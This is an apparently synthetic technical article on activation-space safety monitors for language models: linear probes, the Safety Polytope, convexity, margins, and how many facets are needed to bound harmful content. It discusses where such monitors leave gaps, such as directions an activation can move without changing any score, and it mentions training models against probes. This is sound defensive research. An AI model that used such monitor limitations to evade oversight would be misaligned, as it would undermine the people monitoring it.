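# How many linear constraints it takes to bound harmful content in a language model's activation space

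## Activations, halfspaces and the regions they bound

A large language model processes text by passing long lists of numbers through a stack of layers, and those numbers encode a good deal about what the text means. A safety monitor can read these numbers, which the model has already computed, and flag the ones that look like harmful requests or answers, so a second language model doesn't have to review every conversation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind the monitors that Google DeepMind deployed in Gemini against cyberattack misuse. The monitor in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) caught 93.1% of harmful passages when set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. A second language model reading the text caught 72.7%.

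The simplest monitor of this kind draws one flat boundary through the space of possible activations and flags everything on the far side. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) used several boundaries where earlier monitors used one, and called the result the Safety Polytope. They chose the number of boundaries by trying values from 1 to 60. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, July 2026) directly examines how many are needed. The number matters because each boundary adds parameters to fit and another way to flag a harmless text.

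### From a text to a labelled point

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of d numbers for each token, called the token's activation. The model's design fixes d, which is 4,096 for Llama-2-7B and Ministral-8B and 1,536 for the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, the three open models that Chen and colleagues worked with. Each activation is a point in d-dimensional space, with the d numbers as its coordinates.

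A 200-token text gives 200 points at each layer but usually has a single label, harmful or harmless, so the builder has to decide which point or points represent the text. In their classification experiments, Chen and colleagues used the activation at the last word. When they trained against attacks, they kept every token and gave each one the label of the whole answer, so even the activation at an "and" was labeled harmful if the answer was harmful.

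How a probe combines tokens affects its results. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared six methods on the related task of detecting high-stakes conversations. Using only the last token consistently performed poorly, and methods that used every token performed best. This may not hold for harmful content, but it is a reason not to assume that the last token is enough. Studies also differ in the layer they use. Kramár and colleagues read one from the middle of the model, while Uehara and colleagues read the final block of their largest model.

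Once the points have labels, the builder can fit a linear probe, an idea that Kramár and colleagues trace to Alain and Bengio in 2016. A linear probe has a direction w, which is itself a list of d numbers, and a threshold b. It scores an activation x by multiplying matching coordinates and adding up:

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

The probe flags a point if its score exceeds b. Fitting the probe means adjusting w and b until most harmful examples score above b and most harmless ones score below it. The version in the Gemini paper averages the scores of all the tokens in a prompt. Because the score is linear, this equals the score of the average activation, so the text is still represented by a single point. Taking the highest score instead would flag a text if any one token scored above b.

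This probe needs very little memory or compute. For d = 4,096, it stores 4,097 numbers and does 4,096 multiplications per token, on activations that the model computes anyway. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that slightly more elaborate probes use about a million times less compute than medium-sized language-model monitors.

### Halfspaces, facets and convex sets

A flat boundary divides space into two halfspaces. The boundary is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. In any dimension, a halfspace is the set of all points x with w·x ≤ b, where w is a direction and b is a threshold. A facet is one such linear constraint in a monitor, and K is the number of facets. A linear probe has K = 1.

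A monitor with several facets needs a rule for combining them. In the Safety Polytope, a point counts as safe only if it satisfies all K constraints, so the safe polytope is the intersection of K halfspaces. The monitor flags any point that violates at least one constraint, so the flagged region is the union of the halfspaces' complements. The builder hopes that this region matches the harm region, which is the set of activations that the monitor *should* flag.

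Intersections of halfspaces are always convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two points of the set stays inside the set, as in a solid cube but not a crescent. For each facet, the score of a midpoint is the average of the scores at the two ends, so if both of those are at most b, the midpoint's score is too. The same holds for every other point on the segment. So if a harmful activation lies on the segment between two safe ones, no number of facets can flag it without also flagging at least one of the safe ones.

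A union of halfspaces need not be convex, so adding facets allows non-convex regions. In an invented model with d = 2, the first coordinate rises with violent content and the second with fraud. (Real coordinates rarely have such clear meanings.) Texts A at (0, 0), B at (0, 1) and C at (1, 1) are safe, while D at (2, 0), E at (0, 2) and F at (2, 2) are harmful.

A natural first try is a single facet that adds the two coordinates, w = (1, 1). The table shows its scores alongside those of two facets that each use one coordinate, w = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), both with a threshold of 1.5.

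| Point | Label | Single facet: x₁ + x₂ | Facet 1: x₁ | Facet 2: x₂ | Verdict of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0, 0) | safe | 0 | 0 | 0 | safe |
| B (0, 1) | safe | 1 | 0 | 1 | safe |
| C (1, 1) | safe | 2 | 1 | 1 | safe |
| D (2, 0) | harmful | 2 | 2 | 0 | flagged by facet 1 |
| E (0, 2) | harmful | 2 | 0 | 2 | flagged by facet 2 |
| F (2, 2) | harmful | 4 | 2 | 2 | flagged by both |

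The single facet gives C, D and E the same score. With a threshold of 1.5, it flags all three harmful texts but also wrongly flags C. With a threshold of 2.5, it no longer flags C but misses D and E.

Changing the direction w does not help, because C is the midpoint of D and E. Its score is always the average of theirs, so if D and E both exceed the threshold, C does too. The best single line misclassifies one of the six points, while the two facets together classify all six correctly. Gottlieb, Kaufman and colleagues (2018), in *Learning convex polytopes with margin*, use the same arrangement, with many more points and dimensions, to prove that finding anything close to the smallest workable number of facets is computationally hard.

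F violates both constraints, so either facet could be used to reject it. That hardly matters with six points, but with a hundred thousand harmful examples and thirty facets, a training method needs a way to choose which facet should reject which example. The Safety Polytope's method uses a rule of thumb.

### Margin

The boundary x₁ = 1.5 passes halfway between C and D, half a unit from each. Because this distance depends on the scale of the data, the margin, γ, is defined as the distance after scaling every point to fit in a ball of radius 1. It measures how far off the boundary can be and still separate the points. The farthest point from the origin is F, at a distance of √8 ≈ 2.83, so γ ≈ 0.5 / 2.83 ≈ 0.18.

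When there are several facets, a harmful point can lie well inside most of the constraints, as D does with facet 2, so the definition can't require it to lie beyond every facet. *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* (Patel and Vempala, 2026) requires only that each point outside the polytope lie at least γ beyond *some* facet. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) uses the same condition in the unit ball.

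A second reasonable definition is the distance from a point to the polytope itself. At corners, this can be larger than the distance beyond any facet. F is 0.5 beyond each facet, but the nearest safe position is the corner at (1.5, 1.5), about 0.71 away. The difference can be far larger at a sharp corner. Gottlieb and colleagues show that in the unit ball, a distance of γ from the polytope guarantees a distance of only γ²/2 beyond a facet, so a point 0.1 from the polytope could be only 0.005 beyond a facet. Many of the bounds on the number of examples and running time depend on 1/γ or 1/γ², so the choice of definition can change them by orders of magnitude.

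Real data seldom have a clean gap. For such data, Patel and Vempala define a soft margin, which measures the share of points that lie outside the polytope but within a small distance of it.

### Learning a region to error ε

The pair of facets in the example classifies all six points correctly, but this is little evidence that it would classify a seventh correctly. The builder wants a region that also works on new texts. Learning theory formalizes this goal with a model that Valiant introduced in 1984 and that Patel and Vempala state in its usual form. An unknown process produces texts, and an unknown region of a known type, here an intersection of K halfspaces, determines their labels. The learner receives N labeled examples drawn at random and outputs a rule. It learns to error ε if, with high probability, the rule mislabels at most a fraction ε of new texts from the same process.

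The guarantee holds only "with high probability" because a random sample can be very unrepresentative. With ε = 0.05 and a 99% guarantee, at least 99% of samples of size N would produce a rule that misclassifies at most 5% of new texts.

The guarantee assumes that new texts come from the same process as the training texts and that some polytope with K facets fits the true labels. Either assumption can fail in deployment, because users may write different kinds of text and no such polytope may exist.

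The single number ε also mixes two mistakes with different costs. A false positive is a safe text that the monitor flags, and a false negative is a harmful text that it lets through. The false positive rate is the share of *safe* texts flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of *harmful* texts missed. (Theory papers often call the inside of the polytope "positive", which swaps the two names. Here "positive" always means flagged.)

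A low overall error ε does not by itself show that a monitor is useful. Uehara and colleagues report 6.8% false positives and 5.2% false negatives for a polytope with 36 facets, tested on 29,414 texts balanced between safe and harmful. On balanced data the overall error is the average of the two rates, 6.0%. If only one text in a thousand were harmful, the same monitor would have an error of about 6.8%, nearly all of it from false positives, while a monitor that never flagged anything would have an error of 0.1%.

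For this reason, builders usually fix the false positive rate they can tolerate and report how much harm the monitor catches at that rate. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 1%, and their best language-model monitor caught 55%. They concluded that neither was enough on its own where false alarms reach users, though a probe could serve as a first filter.

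Raising a threshold b reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Adding a facet while keeping the existing ones fixed has the opposite effect, because the monitor still flags everything it did before and may flag more. In practice, builders refit all the facets together, so either type of error may become more or less common.

### BeaverTails

Most of the experiments on the number of facets use one dataset, BeaverTails (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023). It pairs questions that people wrote to provoke bad answers with a language model's replies. Crowdworkers judged each pair against 14 categories of harm, including violence, privacy violation, self-harm and misinformation. The larger release has 333,963 labelled pairs, of which 55.36% are unsafe.

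A pair counts as safe only if it is harmless in all 14 categories, just as an activation is inside the safe polytope only if it satisfies every constraint. This similarity gives little reason to expect K, the number of facets, to be 14, because one category might need several facets and two overlapping categories might share one. Labels for hate speech and discrimination, for example, have a correlation of 0.408.

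The dataset's headline size is also somewhat misleading, because an average of 3.34 crowdworkers judged each pair. The dataset has only 99,734 distinct pairs, built on 16,851 distinct questions. The largest training run by Uehara and colleagues used 268,370 examples, so many of them must repeat the same text. Comparisons of N with a theoretical requirement should probably use the number of distinct pairs, because the theory assumes independent draws.

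Disagreement between annotators also limits how well a monitor can match their labels. Ji and colleagues report that crowdworkers agreed on safe versus unsafe 81.68% of the time. Suppose this is the chance that two of them label the same text alike. Some texts then appear in the data with both labels, and no boundary can match both. If a share p of the annotators is in the minority on a text, two of them disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 2p. A disagreement rate of 18.3% therefore implies an average minority of at least 9.2%, so no monitor could match more than about 91% of the individual labels, whatever its K. The 36-facet polytope's accuracy of 94.0% is above that ceiling, so either its test labels were cleaner than the raw annotations or the agreement figure measures something else.

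## Choosing which side the constraints enclose and in which feature space

The count of 36 facets in Uehara and colleagues' polytope is meaningful only in light of two choices made before fitting. The facets enclose the safe texts and leave the harmful ones outside, and they are defined in a space of 16,384 learned features instead of the activations. On the same texts, a different choice can change the required number of constraints, K, from two to one, or make the task impossible with any K.

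### Enclosing the safe side or the harmful side

A harm polytope encloses the harmful points instead of the safe ones, so the monitor flags a point only if it meets all K constraints. *Polyceptron* (2011), which presents an algorithm for learning polyhedral classifiers, calls two sets K-polyhedrally separable if K constraints can enclose one of them and leave the other outside. Because only one set has to be enclosed, swapping the two can change how many constraints are needed.

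Suppose a single coordinate x measures the medicine dose a text recommends minus the correct dose. Texts at −1, 0 and 1 are safe, and texts at −3 and 3 are harmful, because too little and too much medicine both hurt the patient. Two facets, x ≤ 2 and −x ≤ 2, bound the safe texts. No harm polytope, whatever its number of facets K, can contain the harmful texts and exclude the safe ones, because a convex set that contains −3 and 3 also contains everything between them.

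A single facet also fails, because the convex hull of the harmful texts (the smallest convex set containing them) runs from −3 to 3 and contains all the safe ones. *On the Separability of Stochastic Geometric Objects, with Applications* (2016) includes a proof that one flat boundary separates two finite sets exactly when their convex hulls do not meet. The six texts in the earlier table have the same problem. Two facets enclose A, B and C, but C is the midpoint of D and E, so no harm polytope can contain D and E without C.

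For other harms, it is easier to enclose the harmful texts than the safe ones. Let x₁ measure how strongly a text concerns a dangerous topic and x₂ how far it asks for working instructions. A history of chemical warfare at (4, 0) and a bread recipe at (0, 4) are safe, while a request for help making a chemical weapon, at (2, 2), is harmful. A harm polytope with the conditions x₁ ≥ 1 and x₂ ≥ 1 classifies all three correctly. No safe polytope can, because any polytope that contains the two safe texts also contains their midpoint, which is the harmful text. This depends on the coordinates being graded. If each were only 0 or 1, the harmful text would be at (1, 1), and a safe polytope could exclude it with the single facet x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5.

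Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) built *GAVEL*, a monitor that uses such combinations. They argue that detectors trained on broad misuse datasets raise too many false alarms, such as flagging harmless discussions of ethnic cultures as hate speech. GAVEL detects narrower elements of behavior and combines them with logical rules. Its phishing rule fires when the model is creating content *and* the content directs someone to click something, grant something or give personal information. If each detector were a single facet on the same activation, this rule would define a union of three harm polytopes with two facets each. The match is only approximate because GAVEL usually looks for the elements anywhere in the conversation, so different tokens can satisfy different conditions.

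Such unions matter because some regions are not convex on either side. Suppose x₁ is positive when the patient is an adult and negative for a child, and x₂ is positive for an adult dose and negative for a child's dose. Advice is harmful when exactly one of the two is positive, which logicians call an exclusive or. With one text at each of (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), two facets still work, because the strip −1 ≤ x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 contains both safe texts and neither harmful one. The trouble starts when the texts vary in strength:

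| Text | Label | Midpoint of |
|---|---|---|
| P (3, 1) | safe | |
| Q (−1, −3) | safe | |
| R (1, 1) | safe | S and T |
| S (3, −1) | harmful | |
| T (−1, 3) | harmful | |
| U (1, −1) | harmful | P and Q |

Any convex set containing the safe texts also contains U, and any convex set containing the harmful texts also contains R. *Obstructing Classification via Projection* (2021) gives the general rule that a convex set fails to separate the two sides, whichever side it encloses, only when each side's convex hull contains a point from the other.

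### Why learning theory treats the two sides alike

Patel and Vempala study a function that labels points +1 or −1 according to K unknown halfspaces, and +1 can stand for either safe or harmful content. The outside of an intersection of halfspaces is a union of halfspaces, so an algorithm that learns intersections can also learn unions. The builder flips every training label, runs the algorithm, and flips its answers. The guarantees on the number of examples, running time and error stay the same.

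This symmetry relates a dataset to a copy with all its labels reversed, so it doesn't imply that the safe and harmful texts of a single dataset are equally easy to enclose. In the dose example, two facets enclose the safe side, but the harmful side can't be enclosed at all. The two sides are guaranteed to be equally easy to enclose only at K = 1, because the outside of a halfspace is another halfspace.

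The choice also affects which texts a training method has to divide into groups. *On the complexity of PAC learning in Hilbert spaces* (2023) identifies the main difficulty as dividing the outside class into groups, each of which a single halfspace can exclude. For a safe polytope, these are groups of harmful texts, and BeaverTails' 14 harm categories are a starting point. For a harm polytope, they are groups of safe texts, sorted by which of the polytope's conditions they fail, and ordinary safety datasets don't label safe texts this way. Rozenfeld and colleagues avoid the problem by training each element on its own examples.

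### Unfamiliar harm

A safe polytope flags everything outside it, so it would protect against harms that nobody anticipated if it were closed on every side. But a polytope with few facets in a high-dimensional space is open in most directions. Thirty facets on a 4,096-dimensional activation depend on at most 30 directions, so an activation can move any distance in the remaining 4,066 or more dimensions without changing any score.

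The facets also tend to correspond to harms the builder already knows about. Uehara and colleagues start theirs from clusters of unsafe examples and leave detecting harm types outside BeaverTails to future work. The constraints flag a new kind of harm only if it scores highly on a facet fitted to known kinds.

A harm polytope will usually miss more unfamiliar harm than a safe polytope, because a text must meet every condition to be flagged. It should also flag less unfamiliar harmless text. Adding a facet to an existing harm polytope can only shrink the flagged region, the opposite of its effect on a safe polytope.

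Some methods model the safe side much more completely, though not with a few flat facets. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes one-class detection, in which a detector scores how typical a new input is of safe data without using any harmful examples. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) fitted such a detector to safe English text. They report state-of-the-art results on 18 benchmarks, false positive rates up to 40 times lower than those of specialized safety models, and successful transfer to more than 14 languages. These results are encouraging for the idea of enclosing the safe side, but they give little evidence about a polytope with 30 facets. One-class scores can also fail badly. In the *Local Sparsity* experiments, one method's raw score was essentially uninformative on Gemma-4-26B.

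Combining the two kinds of detector may work better than using either alone. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested monitors on seven kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, that differed from the monitors' safety training data. Guard models, language models trained to spot unsafe text, often failed to generalize. A small guard model with an added detector for unusual inputs did better than a guard model 20 times larger.

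### The argument for a convex safe set

Chen and colleagues have a theoretical reason for enclosing the safe side. They model text generation as a constrained Markov decision process, in which an agent seeks reward while keeping the expected total of each of several costs below a limit. Two of them had earlier studied the geometry of such problems in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which uses driving as an example.

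The argument starts by describing each action in each situation with a vector of features, f. It assumes that every cost is linear in these features, so that cost j is φⱼ·f for some direction φⱼ. A policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, then has a vector of expected total features, f(π), in which later steps count for less. Its expected total cost is φⱼ·f(π), and the requirement that this stay below a limit ξⱼ is

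φⱼ·f(π) ≤ ξⱼ

Each limit on an expected cost defines a halfspace, so several limits together form a polytope. Because the polytope is convex, if two driving policies both respect the limits, so does a driver who chooses between them by coin toss each morning. That driver's expected costs are the average of the two policies' expected costs.

Lindner and colleagues use this to learn from safe demonstrations alone. They take the convex hull of the demonstrations' feature vectors and prove that every policy inside it is safe, and that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions. The number of constraints describing the hull need not equal the number of true constraints, which is another reason not to interpret K as a count of distinct harms.

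The proof concerns averages over a policy's behavior, whereas a monitor classifies single activations. A policy can stay within a limit on average and still give some harmful answers. If a harmful answer scores 1, a harmless one scores 0, and the limit on the average is 0.1, a policy that answers harmfully 5% of the time averages 0.05 and counts as safe. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "safety compensation" for this problem in language models, where training can satisfy a constraint on average without satisfying it on every prompt.

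The coin-toss argument doesn't apply to activations either. Tossing a coin between two answers produces one of them, never a text whose activation is halfway between them. A model that alternates between histories of chemical warfare at (4, 0) and bread recipes at (0, 4) is harmless, but its average activation is (2, 2), the same point as the request for a weapon. So the safety of a mixture is no evidence that a single text at the same point is safe.

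One could make the argument work by assuming that harm is linear in each individual activation and placing a limit on each, but this assumes that the safe activations form a polytope rather than showing it. Lindner and colleagues point out that linearity can be assumed without loss of generality when there are finitely many situations and actions, since each pair can have its own coordinate. For a language model, that would require a coordinate for every possible pair of text and next token. A single facet could then exclude any chosen set of pairs, but fitting it would give no information about unseen pairs. Harm need not be linear in the 4,096 coordinates of an activation, so whether safe activations form a convex set is an empirical question.

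Some indirect evidence suggests that they might. In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) took pairs of inputs that a network assigned to the same class and picked 10 evenly spaced points between their internal representations. They measured convexity as the share of these points that the rest of the network also assigned to that class. Convexity was well above chance for images, audio and other data, including newsgroup posts on 20 topics, and additional training on the labels generally increased it.

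This is weaker support for the Safety Polytope than it first appears. Tětková and colleagues used the network's own predictions as labels, and they prove that these regions are always convex at the last layer, so part of the result was guaranteed. Newsgroup topics are also narrower than "safe", which covers everything from recipes to tax advice. A convex safe set seems a reasonable working assumption when harms lead away from ordinary text in different directions, but it is a poor one when harm depends on a combination of individually harmless features.

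### Raw activations and encoded features

A builder can also change the feature space, and even the choice of which activations to read affects detection. Rozenfeld and colleagues detected an average of 95.5% of their elements' positive examples from the outputs of the model's attention components, which combine information across tokens, and 82.3% from its MLP components, which process each token separately.

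Chen and colleagues place their facets after an encoder, which converts an activation into 16,384 new features. Each feature is a linear score passed through a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The safe set is a polytope in these features, but it can have a quite different shape in the original activation space. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) makes the same distinction for its own version of the method.

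Consider one facet with non-negative weights a₁, …, a_m on m ReLU features. If tᵢ is the linear score inside feature i, the safe region is the set of activations for which

a₁ max(0, t₁) + … + a_m max(0, t_m) ≤ b

Each term is the larger of 0 and aᵢtᵢ, so the left side is the largest sum of aᵢtᵢ over any subset of the features. It is at most b exactly when every subset's sum is at most b. Each sum is linear in the activation, so bounding it by b gives one halfspace. There are 2^m subsets, so the single encoded facet equals an intersection of up to 2^m halfspaces in the original space.

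The six texts from the earlier table, A to F, show how this works. With the features max(0, x₁ − 1) and max(0, x₂ − 1), weights of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the single facet scores 0 on all the safe texts and at least 1 on all the harmful ones. It has four subsets:

| Features in the subset | Constraint on the original coordinates |
|---|---|
| none | 0 ≤ 0.5, which always holds |
| first | x₁ ≤ 1.5 |
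| second | x₂ ≤ 1.5 |
| both | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.5 |

So a monitor with K = 1 in the encoded space replaces three facets in the original space, where two were necessary.

K facets give at most K × 2^m halfspaces. For m = 16,384, 2^m has 4,933 digits, but the bound greatly overstates how flexible the region is, because all the halfspaces are built from the same m directions and many are redundant. Tětková and colleagues also cite findings that ReLU networks typically divide space into far fewer linear pieces than the theoretical maximum.

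Negative weights break the derivation, because a term with a negative weight is the *smaller* of 0 and aᵢtᵢ. In the dose example, max(0, x) + max(0, −x) is the absolute value of x, so one encoded facet can require it to be at most 2 and enclose the safe texts. Reversing the signs of the weights and threshold encloses the values beyond 2 in either direction, which are two separate pieces. One encoded facet can thus enclose whichever side the builder prefers. With mixed signs, it can even solve the exclusive-or example:

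max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁) − max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, −x₁ − x₂) ≤ 0

The left side is −2 for each of the three safe texts and +2 for each of the three harmful ones.

Chen and colleagues state no restriction on the signs of their weights, so their safe region need not be convex in activation space. Uehara and colleagues set each facet's initial weights to the average features of a cluster. These weights are non-negative because ReLU features are never negative, so the initial safe region is convex. However, the training loss has no term that keeps the weights non-negative.

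A rich enough feature space can always reduce K to one on the training data. *On the complexity of PAC learning in Hilbert spaces* notes that a suitable kernel, which implicitly maps the data into an often much larger space, makes the data linearly separable, though finding a good kernel may be computationally infeasible. Curved boundaries, such as cones, can also reduce the number of constraints needed. Using a richer feature space moves the complexity from the facets to the features. For d = 4,096, the encoder has about 67.1 million parameters, while each facet adds 16,385. Thirty facets make up less than 1% of the total, so the number of facets is a poor measure of the monitor's size.

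*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compares one linear facet on raw activations with 16 facets on features from a ReLU encoder. Before any further training of the model, both distinguished harmful from harmless BeaverTails answers about equally well. When the researchers trained models against the monitors, several facets did better than one on a test of honesty, but the encoder brought no further gain. The original model scored 0.47, and training raised this to 0.63 with one raw facet, 0.75 with several raw facets, and 0.70 with 16 encoded facets.

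## How many constraints a region needs in principle

Labelled activations are much easier to separate than the regions they come from. In 4,096 dimensions, one linear constraint can perfectly separate several thousand examples even if their labels are random, but some regions would need more constraints than any computer could store. The number a monitor needs, K, lies somewhere between, and it depends mainly on how many directions harm varies in and how much the boundary curves.

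### Separating a finite sample

In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many ways one flat boundary can split N points. His formula assumes that the points are in general position: no three lie on a line, no four lie in a plane, and so on up to d + 1 points on one flat boundary. The number of different safe-or-harmful labellings that one facet can produce is then

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

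where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The points have 2^N possible labellings in all. If N is at most d + 1, the bracket adds up to 2^(N−1), so one facet can produce every labelling.

In two dimensions, one facet can produce all 8 labellings of three points but only 14 of the 16 labellings of four. If the four points are the corners of a square, the missing two are the exclusive-or patterns, in which opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners differ. Radon showed in 1921 that any d + 2 points can be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap. No facet can separate such groups, so d + 1 (the VC dimension of a single facet) is the largest number of points that one facet can label in every possible way. At 2(d + 1) points it can produce exactly half of the labellings, and the share falls very fast as more points are added.

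For d = 4,096, one facet can therefore produce any labelling of up to 4,097 points, and half of the labellings of 8,194. A facet that perfectly separates 1,500 activations could have done the same with random labels, so the perfect fit provides no evidence about the harm region.

The largest training set of Uehara and colleagues has 268,370 examples. Even if only about 100,000 of the texts are distinct, one facet can produce fewer than one in 10^22,000 of the possible ways to label them. If one facet separated this set perfectly, that would be overwhelming evidence that the labels follow a direction in the activations.

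Activations in real monitors may vary mostly in a few hundred directions, in which case they are not in general position and a facet has less freedom than Cover's formula implies. If they varied in only 500 directions, the halfway point would be 1,002 examples, and a perfect fit to 1,500 would be evidence of a real pattern. An encoder adds freedom, because the formula assumes fixed coordinates but training also adjusts the encoder's 67 million weights. That is probably enough to fit arbitrary labels on all 268,370 examples. A builder can check either case by shuffling the labels and fitting again. If the monitor also separates the examples with shuffled labels, its success with the original labels is not evidence of a real pattern.

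### One facet per cluster

With several facets, even a very large random sample is easy to separate. Suppose each activation has 4,096 coordinates drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Every point is then about 64 units from the origin, but along the direction of any one point, the others rarely extend beyond 7 units, even with 268,370 of them. A facet 30 units from the origin, perpendicular to a harmful point's direction, would flag only that point. One facet per harmful example would fit the whole sample perfectly, however its points were labeled, but would flag almost no new harmful text.

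Grouping the harmful examples into clusters gives a more useful upper bound. If there are C clusters and the convex hull of each one doesn't overlap the convex hull of the safe examples, one facet can cut off each cluster, so K need not exceed C. Uehara and colleagues arrived at 36 facets in roughly this way. They clustered the unsafe examples in each of the 14 BeaverTails categories, chose the number of clusters with a standard score of how well separated they were, and added up the numbers across categories. The total may be well above the smallest workable K. The clustering also used only unsafe examples, so it doesn't guarantee that a flat boundary can separate each cluster from the safe texts.

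Several clusters can often share a facet. Suppose the safe texts fill a small ball around the origin, and 14 harm clusters fill balls of the same size, centered at distance c from the origin in mutually perpendicular directions. A single facet (K = 1) that bounds the sum of all 14 coordinates can separate the harmful texts from the safe ones if the balls' radius is below about 0.13c. More facets allow larger balls, with a limit of 0.19c for two facets that cover seven clusters each and 0.5c for 14 facets.

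Finding the smallest K for a given dataset is hard. Megiddo proved in 1988 that even deciding whether two facets are enough is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. If d and K are both fixed, an exhaustive search takes polynomial time, because one facet can split N points in at most roughly N^d ways. But the search must consider up to about N^(dK) combinations, which is infeasible at d = 4,096. Gottlieb and colleagues' result also rules out a fast method that reliably finds a near-minimal K.

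If a training run fails with 10 facets, the training method may be the cause, and 10 well-placed facets might still be enough. A successful run with 10 facets shows only that the minimum is 10 or fewer.

### Round regions

The cluster bound is small because it assumes that harmful texts form a few clusters. If harmful texts surround the safe ones, many more facets are needed. Let the safe region be a ball of radius 1, and let everything at a distance of 1.1 or more from its centre be harmful. The monitor may classify points in between as either safe or harmful.

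In two dimensions, 8 facets are enough. A facet must stay at least 1 unit from the centre to avoid flagging safe points, so on the circle of radius 1.1 it flags only the points within 24.6° of its own direction. Each facet therefore covers an arc of at most 49.2°, and covering the full 360° takes 7.3 such arcs. Seven facets are just too few because the corners of a regular heptagon around the unit circle reach a radius of 1.110, slightly beyond 1.1, while those of an octagon reach only 1.082.

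In d dimensions, each facet still flags a cap of the sphere measuring 24.6° from centre to edge, but the cap's share of the sphere shrinks very quickly as d grows. By a standard bound, this share is at most exp(−d t²/2), where t = 1/1.1 is the cosine of the 24.6° angle. For d = 100 the exponent is −41.3, so a facet flags at most about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ of the sphere and the monitor needs at least 9 × 10¹⁷ facets. Gorodzha, Hoehner and Kur (2026) quote an equivalent bound by Keith Ball in *Approximating the Euclidean Ball by Polytopes*.

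That figure of nearly 10¹⁸ is a big underestimate, because the exponential bound is loose for such small caps. Calculating the area of the cap exactly gives a much larger minimum:

| Dimensions | Minimum K from the exponential bound | Minimum K from the exact cap area |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 22 |
| 10 | 63 | about 19,000 |
| 100 | 9 × 10¹⁷ | about 10³⁹ |

Gorodzha and colleagues show that the necessary number of facets still grows exponentially with d when the polytope is allowed to misclassify some points, as long as these mistakes are limited to a fixed share of the ball's volume. With a 10% disagreement and d = 100, their lower bound is about 9 × 10²⁴ facets.

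They also show that so many constraints are needed partly because the region is described by its facets. A polytope can also be described as the convex hull of its corners, and a number of corners exponential in √d is enough for the same accuracy, whereas the number of facets must be exponential in d. A monitor could in principle store corner points, much as Lindner and colleagues build a safe set from the convex hull of safe demonstrations. It would then have to solve an optimisation problem for every activation to check whether that activation lies inside the hull.

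Volume is an odd measure of a monitor's errors because activations don't fill space evenly. De, Nadimpalli and Servedio (2023), in *Gaussian Approximation of Convex Sets by Intersections of Halfspaces*, measured error as the probability of misclassifying a random point whose coordinates are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. This is the same kind of error as ε. They studied the ball that contains half of the probability, which has a radius of about √d, and proved that 2^Θ(√d) facets are necessary and sufficient to approximate it with a small constant error. The Θ leaves the constant in the exponent unspecified. If it were 1, the ball would take about 1,000 facets for d = 100 and 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for d = 4,096.

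Their construction needs fewer facets because the facets can cut into the ball. They face random directions at a distance of order d^(1/4) from the centre, so for d = 4,096 they would be around 8 units from the centre, while the ball's surface is 64 units from it. Each facet wrongly flags a small fraction of the ball. A point slightly farther from the centre is slightly more likely to violate any given facet. Over an enormous number of facets this difference adds up, so most points outside the ball violate at least one facet and most points inside violate none.

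Other shapes need different numbers of facets. A cube in d dimensions has 2d. The cross-polytope, a higher-dimensional octahedron, has 2^d, but De and colleagues approximate it with a number exponential in only d^(3/4). They prove that (d/ε)^O(d) facets are enough for any convex set and that some sets need at least 2^Ω(√d), where O and Ω again hide constants. They left open which bound is closer to the number the worst set needs. For some convex sets, a polytope needs very many facets to do even slightly better than guessing. It needs 2^Ω(τ√d) to be right with probability 1/2 + τ.

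*Optimal Sparsification of Gaussian Processes* (Nadimpalli, 2026) proves a bound that doesn't depend on d. It applies to any convex set that can be described by facets, possibly infinitely many, whose boundaries all lie within a distance r of the origin. The number of facets needed for error ε is at most exponential in r⁴/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The result is important in theory, but the bound is too large to help in choosing K. With r = 1, ε = 0.1 and all hidden constants set to 1, the full formula gives about 10^4,000 facets.

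Harm regions need not be shaped like balls, and activations are not Gaussian. These bounds are best read as a warning that a convex safe set may need more than a few dozen facets.

### How many directions harm varies in

The dimension d enters these counts only because a ball is bounded in all d directions. If harm depends on only k directions, and moving an activation in the others doesn't change how harmful it is, the facets need to use only those k directions, so the number needed depends on k rather than d. A ball in two directions takes 8 facets whether d is 2 or 4,096. Enclosing a region on every side takes at least k + 1 facets, as with a triangle in two dimensions, and the table shows how many more a round boundary can need.

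A natural first guess for k is the intrinsic dimension of the activations, the number of coordinates needed to describe them locally. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates it from the distances between each activation and its two nearest neighbours. If μ is the farther distance divided by the nearer one, the estimate is 1 divided by the average of log μ. Neighbours tend to be almost equally far away in high dimensions, so ratios of about 1.05 give an estimate near 20, and about 1.01 give one near 100. In all six models, the estimate started at a moderate value and peaked in the middle layers.

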